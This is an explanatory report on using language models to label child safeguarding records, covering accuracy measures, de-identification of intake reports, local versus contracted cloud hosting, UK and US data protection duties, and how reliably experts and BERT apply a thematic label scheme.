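# Using language models to classify child safeguarding records: accuracy limits, label design and the risks of automated triage

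## Child safeguarding records and how text classification works

Child safeguarding means protecting children from abuse, neglect and exploitation. Public agencies are responsible for much of it, and much of what they know about a family is in free text, such as a teacher's account of a worrying conversation, a social worker's notes on a home visit or the write-up of an investigation. A safeguarding record is any document an agency writes about a child's safety, from the first report of concern to the closed case file.

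Text classification means using a computer program to attach labels to text. A label is a category, such as "domestic violence present", and a label scheme is the full set of labels with their definitions and the rules for applying them. Researchers have used such programs on child welfare records for years, mainly to avoid reading thousands of files by hand. Large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how words are used in context, can handle a wider range of labelling tasks. Qi, Perron and colleagues (2025) point out in *Small Models Achieve Large Language Model Performance* that older methods generally depended on fixed vocabularies or narrow rules, while a single language model can switch between labelling tasks without retraining.

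### The main kinds of record

A case usually begins with a report of concern, which agencies in England call a referral. Anyone can make one. Under the Department for Education's statutory guidance for England, *Working together to safeguard children 2026* (2026), a teacher, nurse or other practitioner who refers a child should include what they know about the child's development, the parents' capacity to meet the child's needs, and any outside pressures on the family. The report exists so that someone can decide what to do next. A supervisor or manager with a social work qualification should make that decision within one working day, choosing among responses that run from urgent protection to an assessment of need. An assessment should take no more than 45 working days from the referral. (These rules may change: a consultation on revising the guidance, the Department for Education's *Improving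 help and child protection* (2026), closed in September 2026.)

Once the agency has taken on a case, the caseworker keeps case notes, a running log of visits, calls, messages and meetings. Under one English council's rules, Nottinghamshire Children's Social Care's *Written Records (Including Retention)* (2023), workers must enter a note within five working days, or by the next working day if a child has come to harm or may be at risk. A note should separate what the worker saw, what other people said and what the worker thinks, and a note of a visit should have its own section for the child's views. The rules list fourteen purposes for recording, including analysing the case, informing colleagues, answering complaints and giving families an account of their history. Case notes can also serve as evidence in legal proceedings, according to *The Accuracy Trap* (2026), a paper on inequality in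 algorithmic allocation.

Case notes accumulate quickly. For *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) worked with a large Canadian agency and obtained 52,748 notes on 720 families, about 73 per family. Caseworkers there also write a Service Plan with most families, usually after the first month, that sets out goals and the activities meant to reach them. Later notes may or may not show whether anyone is working on those activities.

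An investigation summary is a more finished document. In Michigan, where Qi and colleagues obtained theirs, the caseworker writes it after carrying out a formal maltreatment investigation and describes the family's circumstances, the risk factors, the safety assessment and the conclusion. Its form varies with the writer. Qi and colleagues, drawing partly on their own experience with such files, observe that experienced workers may write an analysis that combines several contacts, while newer workers write a chronological log.

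A safeguarding review comes last, and only in the gravest cases. When a child in England dies or suffers serious harm and the local authority knows or suspects abuse or neglect, it must notify a national panel, and the guidance allows it five working days. The local safeguarding partners (council, police and health service) then have 15 working days to submit a rapid review. If they think there is more to learn, they commission a reviewer to write a full report within six months. The report is meant to prevent a recurrence; employers, regulators and the criminal courts deal with blame separately. Wales had its own version, the Child Practice Review. The Welsh Government's *Single Unified Safeguarding Review children's rights impact assessment* (2024) describes a plan to replace it with a single review process. That process started on 1 October 2024, and a team at Cardiff University (2025)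 has built a searchable repository for the new reviews and several older kinds.

### An account, not the event

Before something that happens to a child becomes a database record, several people choose what to ask, whom to believe and what to write down. *Selective Clients' Trajectories in Case Files* (2015), a study of how social workers filter information out of child protection records, divides recording into four overlapping phases: meeting the people involved, making notes, entering them in the information system, and reading the records. Information can drop out at any phase.

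Working conditions may also affect what social workers record. For *Enabling Child-Centred Case Recording in Children's Social Work*, O'Keefe, Geddes and colleagues (2025) held focus groups with 26 practitioners in two English councils and surveyed others. Participants described short timescales and the strain of writing for several audiences at once. In an earlier study that O'Keefe and colleagues summarise, social workers gave "covering their backs" as one reason for recording. A note written with a future inquiry in mind may well differ from one written for the child. Only 7 percent of the people invited to the 2025 survey replied, so its results can't show how common these pressures are.

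The fullest evidence on what gets lost comes from child practice reviews. *Findings from a Thematic Multidisciplinary Analysis of Child Practice Reviews in Wales* (Rees, Fatemi-Dehaghani and colleagues, 2021) covers 20 reviews completed between 2014 and 2019. Researchers from law, criminology and social work each coded every review, so each review had at least three sets of codes. The team then tested the emerging themes on practitioners in two focus groups.

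In 15 of the 20 reviews, they found that some sources of knowledge had been given more weight than others. Professional opinion, such as a medical diagnosis, was treated as objective, while the worries of relatives and neighbours counted for less. In one case, parents had raised concerns about their son, who later ended his life. Within families, professionals tended to believe adults over children and to give mothers' views more weight than those of fathers or children. The child's perspective was sometimes missing altogether. Some children had spoken to professionals only in front of their parents, and in a case involving home schooling the children had been invisible to every service. Many of the reviews themselves also left out the child's perspective on events.

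Rees and colleagues also found recording failures. In one case, children's services received information and never logged it as a referral. Four reviews noted inconsistent language between agencies, including loose descriptions of home conditions in neglect cases. Workers sometimes copied information between siblings' files, which could obscure each child's needs. The published reviews lacked much of their context, partly to protect confidentiality. A national safeguarding board chose the 20 reviews for geographic spread and variety, and they make up perhaps two-thirds of those completed by then. The figure of 15 in 20 is therefore not an estimate for Wales as a whole, still less for ordinary case files.

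A classifier can label only what somebody wrote down. If a neighbour's warning never reached the file, a program that agrees perfectly with expert readers of that file will still miss the warning. Every accuracy figure for these systems measures agreement about a text. It does not measure how well the text matches the child's life, and improving the model cannot settle that question.

### Three uses, and what a mistake costs in each

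Agencies and researchers put labels to three different uses, and a model fit for one may be unfit for another.

*Learning from past cases* means labelling closed files or published reviews in bulk to find patterns, such as how often domestic violence and drug use occur together. A single wrong label doesn't directly change anyone's case, but errors can distort the totals. Qi and colleagues warn that false positives inflate estimates of how common a problem is and can mislead people about which services families need. Random errors partly cancel out in a large sample, but systematic errors, such as regularly missing one community's way of describing abuse, would skew the lessons an agency draws. Researchers usually have time to check the labels by re-reading a sample before anyone acts on the results.

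*Following open cases* means labelling new notes as they arrive, to help a caseworker or manager see where a case stands. The Canadian agency wanted this because it feared its workers were staying involved with some families for longer than necessary. If a program wrongly labels a case as progressing, staff may not notice that it has stalled, or a manager may close it too early. If the program misses real progress, the worker loses time checking, and the family may live with an intrusive service for longer than it needs to. The main protection is that the worker knows the family and can overrule the label if she checks it.

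*Triage* means deciding which reports or cases people look at first, more closely, or not at all. A false negative can delay help to a child in danger, and the error tends to go unnoticed because the low label is why nobody opens the file. A false positive can bring an enquiry to a family that did not need one, and it pushes other cases back in the queue. Lukmanjaya, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging AI to Investigate Child Maltreatment Text Narratives*, list unnecessary family separation as a possible result of misclassification and argue that the final decision should rest on human expertise.

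### Four methods and one sentence

Suppose a case note contains this sentence: "Mum says he hasn't hit her since spring, but shouting is still a trigger for Ella, who hid under the table." An agency wants to know whether the labels "domestic violence" and "firearm in the home" apply.

**Keyword rules** compare the text with lists of words. "Hit" is on the violence list and "trigger" is on the firearms list, so the program assigns both labels, and the firearm label is wrong. A programmer can add a rule that cancels "hit" after "hasn't", but the program will then miss the violence before spring. Rules work better where the vocabulary is narrow. Qi and colleagues describe an earlier project that ran an expert dictionary of firearm terms over 75,809 investigation documents with only 4 percent false positives, though this figure doesn't show how many guns the dictionary missed. Rules also make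 it easy to see which word caused an error. Lukmanjaya and colleagues recommend testing such simple methods before moving to models whose workings nobody can inspect.

**Topic models** start without any labels. Moon and colleagues used one called BERTopic, which turns each text into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. It then compresses the lists and looks for dense clusters. People have to work out what each cluster is about. The Canadian case notes produced 60 clusters, which four of the researchers read and named before two colleagues from the agency corrected the broader groupings. Ella's sentence would probably be grouped with other texts on family conflict, under the theme that the team called "Anger Management Conflict & Safety". That theme describes the subject fairly well but does not answer the agency's question, because a note about a father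 finishing an anger management course could fall in the same cluster as a note about an assault.

Developers build **fine-tuned classifiers** by training an existing language model further on records that people have already labelled, adjusting its internal numbers until its output matches their labels. For a new text, the classifier typically gives each label a score between 0 and 1. It might give Ella's sentence 0.58 for domestic violence and only 0.03 for a firearm, because its training included many notes in which "trigger" had nothing to do with guns. With a cut-off of 0.5, it would apply only the violence label. Lowering the cut-off catches more real cases but also produces more false ones, so an agency can choose a cut-off that suits its purpose. The labelled examples also determine whether the classifier counts violence that stopped in spring, and any inconsistency in them affects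 its results. The main obstacle is a shortage of training data, which Lukmanjaya and colleagues name as a serious limit in this field.

**Prompted generative models** need no further training. A user writes an instruction, the model generates text in reply, and a small program extracts the label from it. When the instruction contains no worked examples, researchers call the method zero-shot classification. Qi and colleagues wrote prompts that stated the yes-or-no task, defined the risk factor and specified the required answer format. The answer can depend heavily on the definition. Their definition of domestic violence required an active service need at the time of the investigation. Ella's sentence is hard to classify under that definition, because the hitting may have stopped but the shouting may amount to psychological abuse. Their definition of substance-related problems included past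 use. If the domestic violence definition had also included past violence, the answer would clearly be yes.

Small changes in a prompt's wording can also alter the output. Moon and colleagues tried several prompts and chose one that asked the model to summarise the note, then answer "Yes" or "No" on whether the summary showed progress towards a given activity. Users can also set the "temperature", which controls how random the reply is. Qi and colleagues kept it at 0.2 so that the same record would nearly always get the same label.

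### One label or several

Some schemes allow each text exactly one label and others allow as many as apply, which changes what the results mean. *Validation of a Small Language Model for DSM-5 Substance Category Classification* (Perron, Stoll and colleagues, 2026) uses the substance categories of the main American psychiatric manual, and a parent who misuses both alcohol and opioids fits two of them. A single-label scheme would record only one of the two substances and undercount the other. Single labels suit questions with one answer, such as which team should receive a report. Risk factors tend to occur together, so a common solution is to ask a separate yes-or-no question about each.

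### How to measure accuracy

Researchers score a program by comparing its output with reference labels. These labels usually come from people who have read the same texts and who do not always agree with one another. In an example with 100 invented investigation summaries, each with the same two yes-or-no labels, the program's results fall into four groups.

| | Domestic violence | Firearm in the home |
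|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP): label applies, program gave it | 24 | 2 |
| False positives (FP): label does not apply, program gave it | 6 | 2 |
| False negatives (FN): label applies, program withheld it | 16 | 3 |
| True negatives (TN): label does not apply, program withheld it | 54 | 93 |
| All records | 100 | 100 |

The standard measures follow from these counts.

| Measure | Formula | Domestic violence | Firearm in the home |
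|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 24/30 = 0.80 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 24/40 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |
| Specificity | TN / (TN + FP) | 54/60 = 0.90 | 93/95 = 0.98 |
| F1 | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 48/70 = 0.69 | 4/9 = 0.44 |

Precision is the share of records that should have a label, out of all those given it. Recall, which many papers call sensitivity, is the share of records given the label, out of all those that should have it. Specificity is the share of records not given the label, out of all those that should not have it. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays low if either is low.

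There are two ways to combine F1 across labels. Micro-F1 pools every decision first. Together the two labels have 26 true positives, 8 false positives and 19 false negatives, so micro-F1 is 52/79, or 0.66. Macro-F1 averages the separate scores and gives each label equal weight: (0.69 + 0.44) / 2, or 0.57. The gap arises because domestic violence, with 40 true cases against 5, dominates the pool. A paper that reports only micro-F1 can therefore conceal poor results on rare labels, and in safeguarding the rare labels are often the alarming ones. (If a scheme gives every text exactly one label, each mistake is a false positive for one label and a false negative for another, and micro-F1 across all the labels is simply the share of texts labelled correctly.)

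Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. On domestic violence, the program matches the reference labels in 78 of 100 records, so p_o is 0.78. The program applies the label to 30 percent of records and the human readers apply it to 40 percent. If both labelled at random at those rates, they would both apply the label in 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 of records and both withhold it in 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42, so p_e is 0.54. Kappa is then (0.78 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.24/0.46, or 0.52. For firearms, the observed agreement is 95 percent, but the agreement expected by chance is 91.4 percent, so kappa is 0.42. A program that never reported a firearm would also agree with the readers 95 percent of the time, but its kappa would be zero.

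Qi and colleagues describe kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 as moderate agreement, from 0.61 to 0.79 as substantial, and 0.80 or above as almost perfect. These bands are a convention and don't reflect the consequences of errors. Both labels in the example reach "moderate" even though the program missed three of the five firearms. Precision and kappa also depend on the base rate, the share of all records to which a label truly applies, so a score from one set of records may not hold for another.

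The most important measure depends on how the classifier is used. A researcher studying past cases would count 30 domestic violence records instead of the true 40, but could correct for that if the error rates were known and stable. A manager following open cases might care more about precision, since workers soon stop checking alerts that are usually wrong. In triage, recall is the first figure to check, because at a recall of 0.60 the classifier would miss domestic violence in 16 of the 40 families living with it.

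## Protecting identities and keeping records in secure systems

Agencies have good reason to hesitate before letting a language model read safeguarding records to label them. A child protection file names people who never agreed to appear in it. If the file leaked, a violent parent could learn who made the report or where the other parent now lives.

South Australia's Department for Child Protection writes an intake report when someone raises a concern about a child. Each report has 15 sections, which include names, dates of birth, addresses and phone numbers for the child, other children, the alleged perpetrators and the wider family. They also cover ethnicity, language, court orders, earlier reports and whether the parents know that someone has reported them. In a sample of 100 reports, the average report mentioned people by name about 75 times, according to *De-identification of child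 protection intake reports using relationship-based replacement (DI-REBAR)* (Lukmanjaya, Cox and colleagues, 2026). The department receives about 87,000 reports a year, too many for staff to black out the names by hand.

### Why removing names is not enough

A name or phone number can identify someone on its own, so statisticians call it a direct identifier. Indirect identifiers, such as a school, a hospital or a date, identify people only in combination. Some facts are unusual enough to identify a family without any of these. If a file describes a grandmother raising triplets in a village with one school, anyone from the village would recognise her, and a stranger might find her through the local newspaper's website. Re-identification means working out who a record is about after someone has removed the names.

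The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to consider risks of identification that are reasonably likely and ignore those that are purely theoretical. The ICO's *How do we ensure anonymisation is effective?* recommends starting with a "motivated intruder" test, which asks whether a determined person could identify someone in the data. Organisations should also consider hackers and rogue employees. In child protection, the likeliest intruder may be an ex-partner or relative who already knows some of the case history and needs only a date or a phrase to recognise the people involved.

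Replacing each name with a code, known as pseudonymisation, lowers the risk. Data protection law still applies to pseudonymised personal data, as the law firm RPC explains in its summary, *ICO publishes new guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*.

### Replacing names with family roles

Blanking out names helps protect people, but it can also remove facts needed to classify the report. The table shows four versions of an invented two-sentence report received on 6 May.

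| Version | Text |
|---|---|
| Original | On 3 May Dean punched Karen while Josh watched. On 5 May Karen slapped Josh, and Ruth took him to Northfield Hospital. |
| Blanks | On REDACTED REDACTED punched REDACTED while REDACTED watched. On REDACTED REDACTED slapped REDACTED, and REDACTED took him to REDACTED. |
| Codes | On DATE 1 PERSON 1 punched PERSON 2 while PERSON 3 watched. On DATE 2 PERSON 2 slapped PERSON 3, and PERSON 4 took him to PLACE 1. |
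| Family roles | On DDAY-3 FATHER punched MOTHER while CHILD watched. On DDAY-1 MOTHER slapped CHILD, and GRANDMOTHER took him to HOSPITAL. |

If names are replaced with blanks, nobody can tell whether the punch was domestic violence, an assault on a child or a fight between brothers. If they are replaced with codes, readers can tell that the person who was punched later slapped someone, but not who is the parent and who is the child. If they are replaced with family roles, it is clear that the labels for domestic violence and physical abuse of a child both apply, and that the two incidents have different perpetrators. People labelling reports by hand need this information too. When Lukmanjaya's team tried to label redacted reports, they could not fully verify their labels without going back to the originals, so blanks would also make the reference labels less reliable.

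DI-REBAR, a method that Lukmanjaya and colleagues published in October 2026, produces text like that in the last row. It relies mainly on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe the form of a date, a phone number or a name, and it does not use a language model.

The program first converts each report from PDF into a standard structure. It then reads the sections that list alleged perpetrators and family members and builds a temporary table of each person's name and relationship to the child. If a man appears in one section as the alleged perpetrator and in another as the father, he gets a single combined label, so that a later reader doesn't mistake him for two men. (The label records an allegation. The data did not include the outcomes of investigations.)

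Next, the program generates possible forms of each name, such as "Hale, Dean", "D. Hale" and "Dean", and searches the whole report for them. It looks for the longest forms first, because replacing "Dean" too early could leave "Hale" behind. It does not search for surnames alone, since a whole family may share one. It also checks addresses and phone numbers against the relationship table, and replaces an address that matches nobody with "UNKNOWN ADDRESS". The date of the report becomes "DDAY" and other dates become a number of days before or after it, which hides the calendar date but keeps the order of events. Clock times become parts of the day, such as "AFTER MIDNIGHT". The program uses official lists to find the names of schools, early learning centres, hospitals and prisons in the text, and replaces each name with the type of place.

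The labels apply only within one report, so "CHILD" in one document is not linked to "CHILD" in another. Neither an intruder nor a researcher can therefore assemble a family's history across several reports. That suits a study of past cases, but a system for following open cases would need to link related notes.

### What the test found

The department gave the team 10,000 randomly selected reports from July 2022 to June 2024. One researcher marked every identifier by hand in 200 of them to develop the method and in another 100 for the final test. The table gives the counts for those 100 reports and the recall calculated from them. The published recall scores differ from the calculated ones by up to 0.04. No prisons appeared in the test reports.

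| Identifier | Removed | Missed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6,884 | 524 | 0.93 |
| Addresses | 993 | 8 | 0.99 |
| Phone numbers | 464 | 2 | 1.00 |
| Dates | 2,665 | 19 | 0.99 |
| Times | 509 | 32 | 0.94 |
| Schools | 95 | 10 | 0.90 |
| Early learning centres | 11 | 6 | 0.65 |
| Hospitals | 32 | 20 | 0.62 |
| Reference numbers | 549 | 23 | 0.96 |
| All | 12,202 | 644 | 0.95 |

Precision was also high, at 0.91 or above for every type. But a score of 0.95 is less reassuring for privacy than for most labelling tasks, because one missed name may expose a family. On average, the program missed more than five mentions of a name per report.

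Most of the leaks have simple causes. In 32 of the 100 reports, the program missed someone whose name did not appear in the structured sections. In the invented example, it would miss Ruth's name if nobody had listed her in the family network. It missed misspelt names in 16 reports and nicknames in 11. It also missed hospitals when the writer used initials or a shortened name, and most of the dates it missed had no year. Some of these errors could be prevented when the information is first recorded, and the team suggests adding a field for nicknames to the intake form.

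Lukmanjaya and colleagues argue that a nickname left in the text is often too ambiguous to identify anyone. That is plausible for "Johnny", but less so for the full name of a neighbour or new partner who appears only in the narrative. The team did not formally estimate the risk of re-identification, for example by trying to match the reports to other records. The same researcher marked both the development set and the test reports, because access rules prevented the use of an independent checker. The team assumed that no malicious insider would have access, and left rare events in the text, relying on restricted access to protect those families. They conclude that people must still check the output, though this takes much less work than removing every identifier by hand. They also suggest showing vaguer labels, such as "ADULT" instead of "MOTHER", to users with lower clearance.

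In 11 reports the program also mishandled names outside the usual Western pattern, such as hyphenated names or a first name identical to the surname. It could then give a child the father's label. This error matters more for classification than for privacy, because it still hides the child's identity but changes who did what to whom. If these names are more common in some communities, the resulting errors will be too. The study also left out records about Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander children. The team says those records would require a separate study designed with Indigenous researchers. The scores are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on them.

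### Running the model on the agency's own computers

Another approach is to leave the names in the text and use a local model, which runs on the agency's or research team's own computers. The model can run without an internet connection, and nobody has to send a record to an outside company. Qi and colleagues processed their Michigan investigation summaries this way, on a single workstation with a 48-gigabyte graphics processor. They estimate that a computer costing $2,000 to $3,000 could run one of their best small models and label 1,000 records in about an hour. *Human services organizations and the responsible integration of AI* (Perron, Goldkind and colleagues, 2025) reports that the research group routinely labels batches of 50,000 case notes in 48 hours on one secure server, or about 3.5 seconds per note.

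Local hosting also lets the agency control which version of the model it uses. A cloud provider may change or withdraw a model without notice, and the agency's earlier accuracy tests may then no longer apply. A downloaded model stays the same until the agency replaces it, so a team can reproduce its results a year later. However, the agency has to install any improvements itself and then retest the model.

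Lukmanjaya and colleagues are more doubtful than Qi's team that agencies can afford the hardware. This may be partly because they worked in the department's Adelaide office on an offline laptop it had issued, while Qi's team had a powerful workstation. The tasks also differ, and a model that can answer yes-or-no questions about a summary may not be able to find every name in a long report.

An agency that keeps its records in the building must still decide who may see them. A caseworker normally opens the files of families she works with, but a classification project may collect thousands of files in one folder, where a single careless or malicious employee could do far more damage. The software may also log the text it receives and the answers it produces. A spreadsheet with "domestic violence: yes" beside a case number is sensitive even without the narrative, so the agency needs rules for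 deleting outputs as well as inputs.

The agency must also have a lawful purpose for the labelling, wherever the data is processed. A manager might later use labels that researchers made for a study of past cases to rank open ones, even though nobody has tested the labels for that purpose. To prevent this, the agency needs a rule about reuse and someone with the authority to enforce it.

### The case for contracted cloud services

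Agencies that cannot run their own models can buy a service under a contract that restricts what the supplier does with the data. East Sussex County Council's *Privacy notice for use of artificial intelligence (AI) in Children’s Social Care* describes such an arrangement for Microsoft Copilot and Beam Notes, which staff use to transcribe meetings and draft notes. Staff may not put case information into publicly available AI tools. The suppliers may not use the information for their own purposes, share it, or train AI systems on it. Staff check each draft, copy the approved text into the case system, and delete the recording and transcript. If a supplier processes data outside the UK, legal safeguards such as approved contract terms must cover the transfer.

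The council uses these tools for note-taking, but a similar contract could cover a classifier. The advantages of using an outside supplier are largely practical. A small agency may have nobody who can maintain a server, and a large supplier may protect its computers better than the agency could. Social Work England's *Understanding the emerging use of artificial intelligence (AI) in social work education* describes the cost of customised AI as prohibitive for many social care providers. Cloud services also offer models too large to run on an ordinary workstation, although small local models do well on some labelling tasks.

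The main objection is that the agency, and even more so the families, must trust the supplier to keep to the contract. A privacy notice sets out the rules but is no evidence that everyone follows them. Qi and colleagues also point out that suitably protected hosting costs extra. They worry about models changing too, but this seems easier to deal with, because an agency could negotiate a fixed version or advance notice of changes.

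For a one-off study of closed files, a local model looks like the better choice because the work is temporary and nobody needs an answer within seconds. An agency that wants labels on every new note has to keep the system secure and running all year, so a contracted service has more to offer it.

### Data protection duties in the UK and the US

The UK's main data protection law, the UK GDPR, applies to both local and cloud systems. An organisation first needs a lawful basis, or legal ground, for using personal data. A new basis called "recognised legitimate interest" has been available since 5 February 2026, as Mayer Brown's *ICO Issues Guidance on Recognized Legitimate Interest* (2026) explains. It covers safeguarding, so a charity could rely on it to report a neglected child, but a council generally can't use it for its own child protection work. According to the ICO's *Safeguarding condition*,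 a body whose public functions include safeguarding will probably rely on "public task", or on "legal obligation" where a law requires the processing.

The safeguarding condition requires the use of data to be necessary, targeted and proportionate. The ICO takes "necessary" to mean "more than just useful". A sensible agency would apply the same test to a classifier. If the investigation summary is enough to answer the question, giving the classifier the whole file is hard to justify.

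Safeguarding records nearly always contain information that has extra legal protection. Article 9 of the UK GDPR requires organisations to meet a further condition before using data such as health, ethnicity or sexual orientation. Article 10 restricts the use of data about criminal offences, which can include unproven allegations.

The ICO's *Safeguarding compatibility condition* allows an organisation to reuse information that it collected for another purpose if this is necessary to safeguard a child, an at-risk adult or a group of such people. Labelling open cases to find children who need help might qualify, but a study of closed files for general learning is less likely to and may need a different legal ground.

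Most projects of this kind will also need a data protection impact assessment, a written analysis of the risks to the people in the records. *UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR)*, a guide for businesses in Northern Ireland, lists large-scale use of Article 9 or criminal offence data among the cases that always require one. The ICO's *When do we need to do a DPIA?* also requires one for projects that combine innovative technology with another risk factor. If the assessment finds a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, the organisation must consult the ICO before starting the project.

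In England, a new duty to share information took effect on 30 September 2026. The *Children's Wellbeing and Schools Act 2026* (2026) applies it to bodies such as councils, the police and health services, and to organisations that provide safeguarding services for them. A body must pass on information that it considers relevant to a child's welfare if it thinks this may help the recipient's safeguarding work, unless it believes that sharing would be worse for the child than not sharing. ESCB's notice to local agencies, *Information Sharing Duty* (2026), says that consent is not required where the sharing is lawful and proportionate. Data protection law still governs how bodies share the information (Powell, 2026, *From today 30 September new Information Duty Statutory Guidance comes into force*).

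The duty may make files fuller, which would help a classifier but put more people's details at risk. It does not give general permission to build a research dataset, because each disclosure has to serve safeguarding work. The same Act allows ministers to introduce a consistent identifier, a single number for each child across different agencies' records. Agencies would have to include it only where it directly helps safeguarding, and the Act excludes help that comes through "a trial, study, audit or any other indirect means". Because the number makes records easier to link, it also makes a child easier to re-identify, so researchers would normally want to remove it.

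In the United States, privacy rules depend on the type of information and on the state. Qi and colleagues list three sets of federal rules: HIPAA for health information, FERPA for education records and 42 CFR Part 2 for substance use treatment records. A single child welfare file may contain all three types of information. Qi and colleagues argue that local models can comply with these rules because no data leaves the agency. Cloud analysis may also be lawful if the provider signs a business associate agreement, the contract HIPAA requires when an outside company handles protected health information. Consumer chatbots generally come without such an agreement.

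### Restricted access in Wales

Reviewers remove or replace personal identifiers before a report enters the Wales Safeguarding Repository, the searchable collection of reviews at Cardiff University. The repository also has controls on its users. Under the Welsh Government's *Privacy Notice* (2024), staff still treat every report as personal data, because an internet search might reveal who it is about, especially if the case was in the news. The Welsh Government is legally responsible for the data, and the university may process it only on the government's instructions and must keep it in the UK. When a report arrives, software automatically tags it with key themes.

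Anyone who wants to read the reports in the Welsh Government's *Wales Safeguarding Repository* must register with a central coordination hub and renew after 12 months. The terms of use permit purposes such as preparing a new review, training, research and improving practice. Any other use requires written consent. Users may not try to identify people in the reports or disclose information that isn't already widely public. Anyone who publishes work based on the collection must consider whether combining it with outside material could identify someone, and must send the hub a copy. The system records when users log in and what type of data they open.

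These controls have limits. Users may download whole reports, and the access records cannot show what happens to a copy on someone's laptop. The terms also do not mention AI tools. Pasting a report into a public chatbot would probably break the confidentiality rule, but a busy practitioner might not realise this. An explicit ban like the one in East Sussex would be clearer. The repository also keeps its reports indefinitely. A report that was safe when added may become easier to trace as more information about the case appears online, so the government would need to reassess old reports as well as new ones.

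## Designing labels that people can apply consistently

Once an agency has a safe copy of its records, someone has to choose the labels and write down what each one means. If two trained readers can't apply a label the same way, a program has no consistent answers to learn from, and nobody can properly measure the program's accuracy.

Social scientists at Cardiff University faced this problem when they wanted to sort safeguarding reviews by subject. *Predicting Themes within Complex Unstructured Texts* (Edwards, Rogers and colleagues, 2020) describes the resulting scheme and a test of whether other experts could apply it.

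### The Cardiff scheme

Several subject experts developed the scheme together through thematic analysis, in which researchers read the texts, note recurring subjects and group them under broader headings. A social science team then used NVivo, a program for marking up documents, to label most of the text in 27 reviews, apart from the appendices. Passages varied in length and could have more than one theme.

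The scheme has five top themes. *Guiding Generative Language Models for Data Augmentation in Few-Shot Text Classification* (Edwards, Ushio and colleagues, 2021) reports 34 sub-themes below them. The examples in the table paraphrase sentences from the 2020 paper.

| Theme | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Contact with agencies | Dealings with services before the incident | A man hurts his ankle and sees a GP |
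| Indicative behaviour | Conduct that might signal a risk to self or others, such as aggression or earlier offences | The perpetrator has long misused alcohol and committed crimes |
| Indicative circumstances | Personal circumstances that might signal a risk, such as debt or relationship problems | A couple's relationship depends on an informal sublet |
| Mental health issues | Any sign of a mental health problem in anyone involved | Someone has a diagnosis of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder |
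| Reflections | Key lessons from the review | Agencies are unsure what to share when victim and perpetrator live in different areas |

The themes overlap a good deal. All five fit this invented sentence: "The GP saw him twice about his drinking and low mood after he lost his job, and the panel believes she should have told the health visitor." The scheme mixes different kinds of question. "Contact with agencies" concerns an event, "mental health issues" concerns a person, and "reflections" concerns the reviewer's reason for writing the sentence. A lesson always has a subject, so "reflections" will usually overlap with another theme.

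Allowing several labels solves part of the problem. Readers must still decide whether to label every subject in a passage or only the main ones, and how much evidence a theme needs. The word "indicative" makes this harder, because the reader has to judge whether a fact might signal a risk. Readers of a review already know the outcome, so almost any earlier trouble can look like a warning.

Edwards and colleagues describe the scheme's themes as specifically relevant to domestic homicide and mental health homicide. None of the five top themes is about the child's own view, which Rees and colleagues found missing from some child practice reviews. An agency would need to check whether the scheme covers what matters in children's cases before using it for them.

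### Testing the scheme on two outside experts

For the 2020 study, two social scientists who had not helped to create the scheme labelled 100 single sentences from the original 27 reviews and 100 three-sentence passages from other reviews. The team used Cohen's kappa to measure how far the two validators agreed. It also calculated each validator's F1 score against the reference labels and averaged the two scores.

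The same table gives results for BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. The team fine-tuned it on 2,736 labelled sentences from the 27 reviews.

| Theme | Sentences: kappa | Sentences: expert F1 | Sentences: BERT F1 | Passages: kappa | Passages: expert F1 | Passages: BERT F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contact with agencies | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Indicative behaviour | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
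| Indicative circumstances | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| Mental health issues | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Reflections | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| Published average | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

(BERT's five sentence scores actually average 0.59, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.)

An average kappa of 0.40 is low for a scheme meant to produce reference labels. The validators agreed most on mental health, where writers tend to use recognisable words such as "depression". They agreed much less on "indicative behaviour", which requires a judgement about risk. With only 100 texts in each set, chance could easily move a kappa by 0.1 or more, so the exact order of the themes is unreliable.

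The validators may have agreed about as often on passages as on sentences, even though kappa for "contact with agencies" fell from 0.48 to 0.31. The theme applied to about half the sentences in the pool the team sampled from, but to 73 of the 100 passages. If the validators used the label at roughly those rates, they agreed on about 74 sentences and 73 passages. Kappa would then have fallen because it discounts chance agreement, which is more likely when two people both use a label most of the time. F1 has the opposite weakness, because applying a common label liberally can raise the score. A program that put "contact with agencies" on every passage would have scored 0.84, higher than both BERT and the experts.

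### Did the model beat the experts?

On single sentences, BERT scored 0.61 and the expert validators, who were social scientists, scored 0.45. Both scores measure agreement with the people who made the scheme. BERT had learned from thousands of those people's decisions, while the validators, as Edwards and colleagues acknowledge, had no prior knowledge of the scheme. The scores therefore don't show that the model understands safeguarding reviews better than social scientists do.

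The sentence test was also unfair to careful readers, because each sentence inherited the label the original team had given to its whole passage. Suppose a passage begins "He had taken medication for depression since 2012" and goes on to explain that agencies failed to share this information. If the team labelled the passage "reflections", a validator who saw only the first sentence and chose "mental health issues" would be marked wrong.

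This seems to have happened quite often. The validators agreed with each other most on mental health sentences, but their F1 against the reference labels was only 0.42. Edwards and colleagues attribute the mismatch to sentences that mention a problem such as depression but were given another reference label because of the surrounding text. BERT matched the reference label on many of these. It could not see the surrounding text either, so it had probably learned the original team's labelling habits. It may also have recognised details from neighbouring sentences in its training data. That can't explain most of its lead, though, because its average score on single sentences fell only from 0.59 to 0.56 when the team tested it on unfamiliar reviews.

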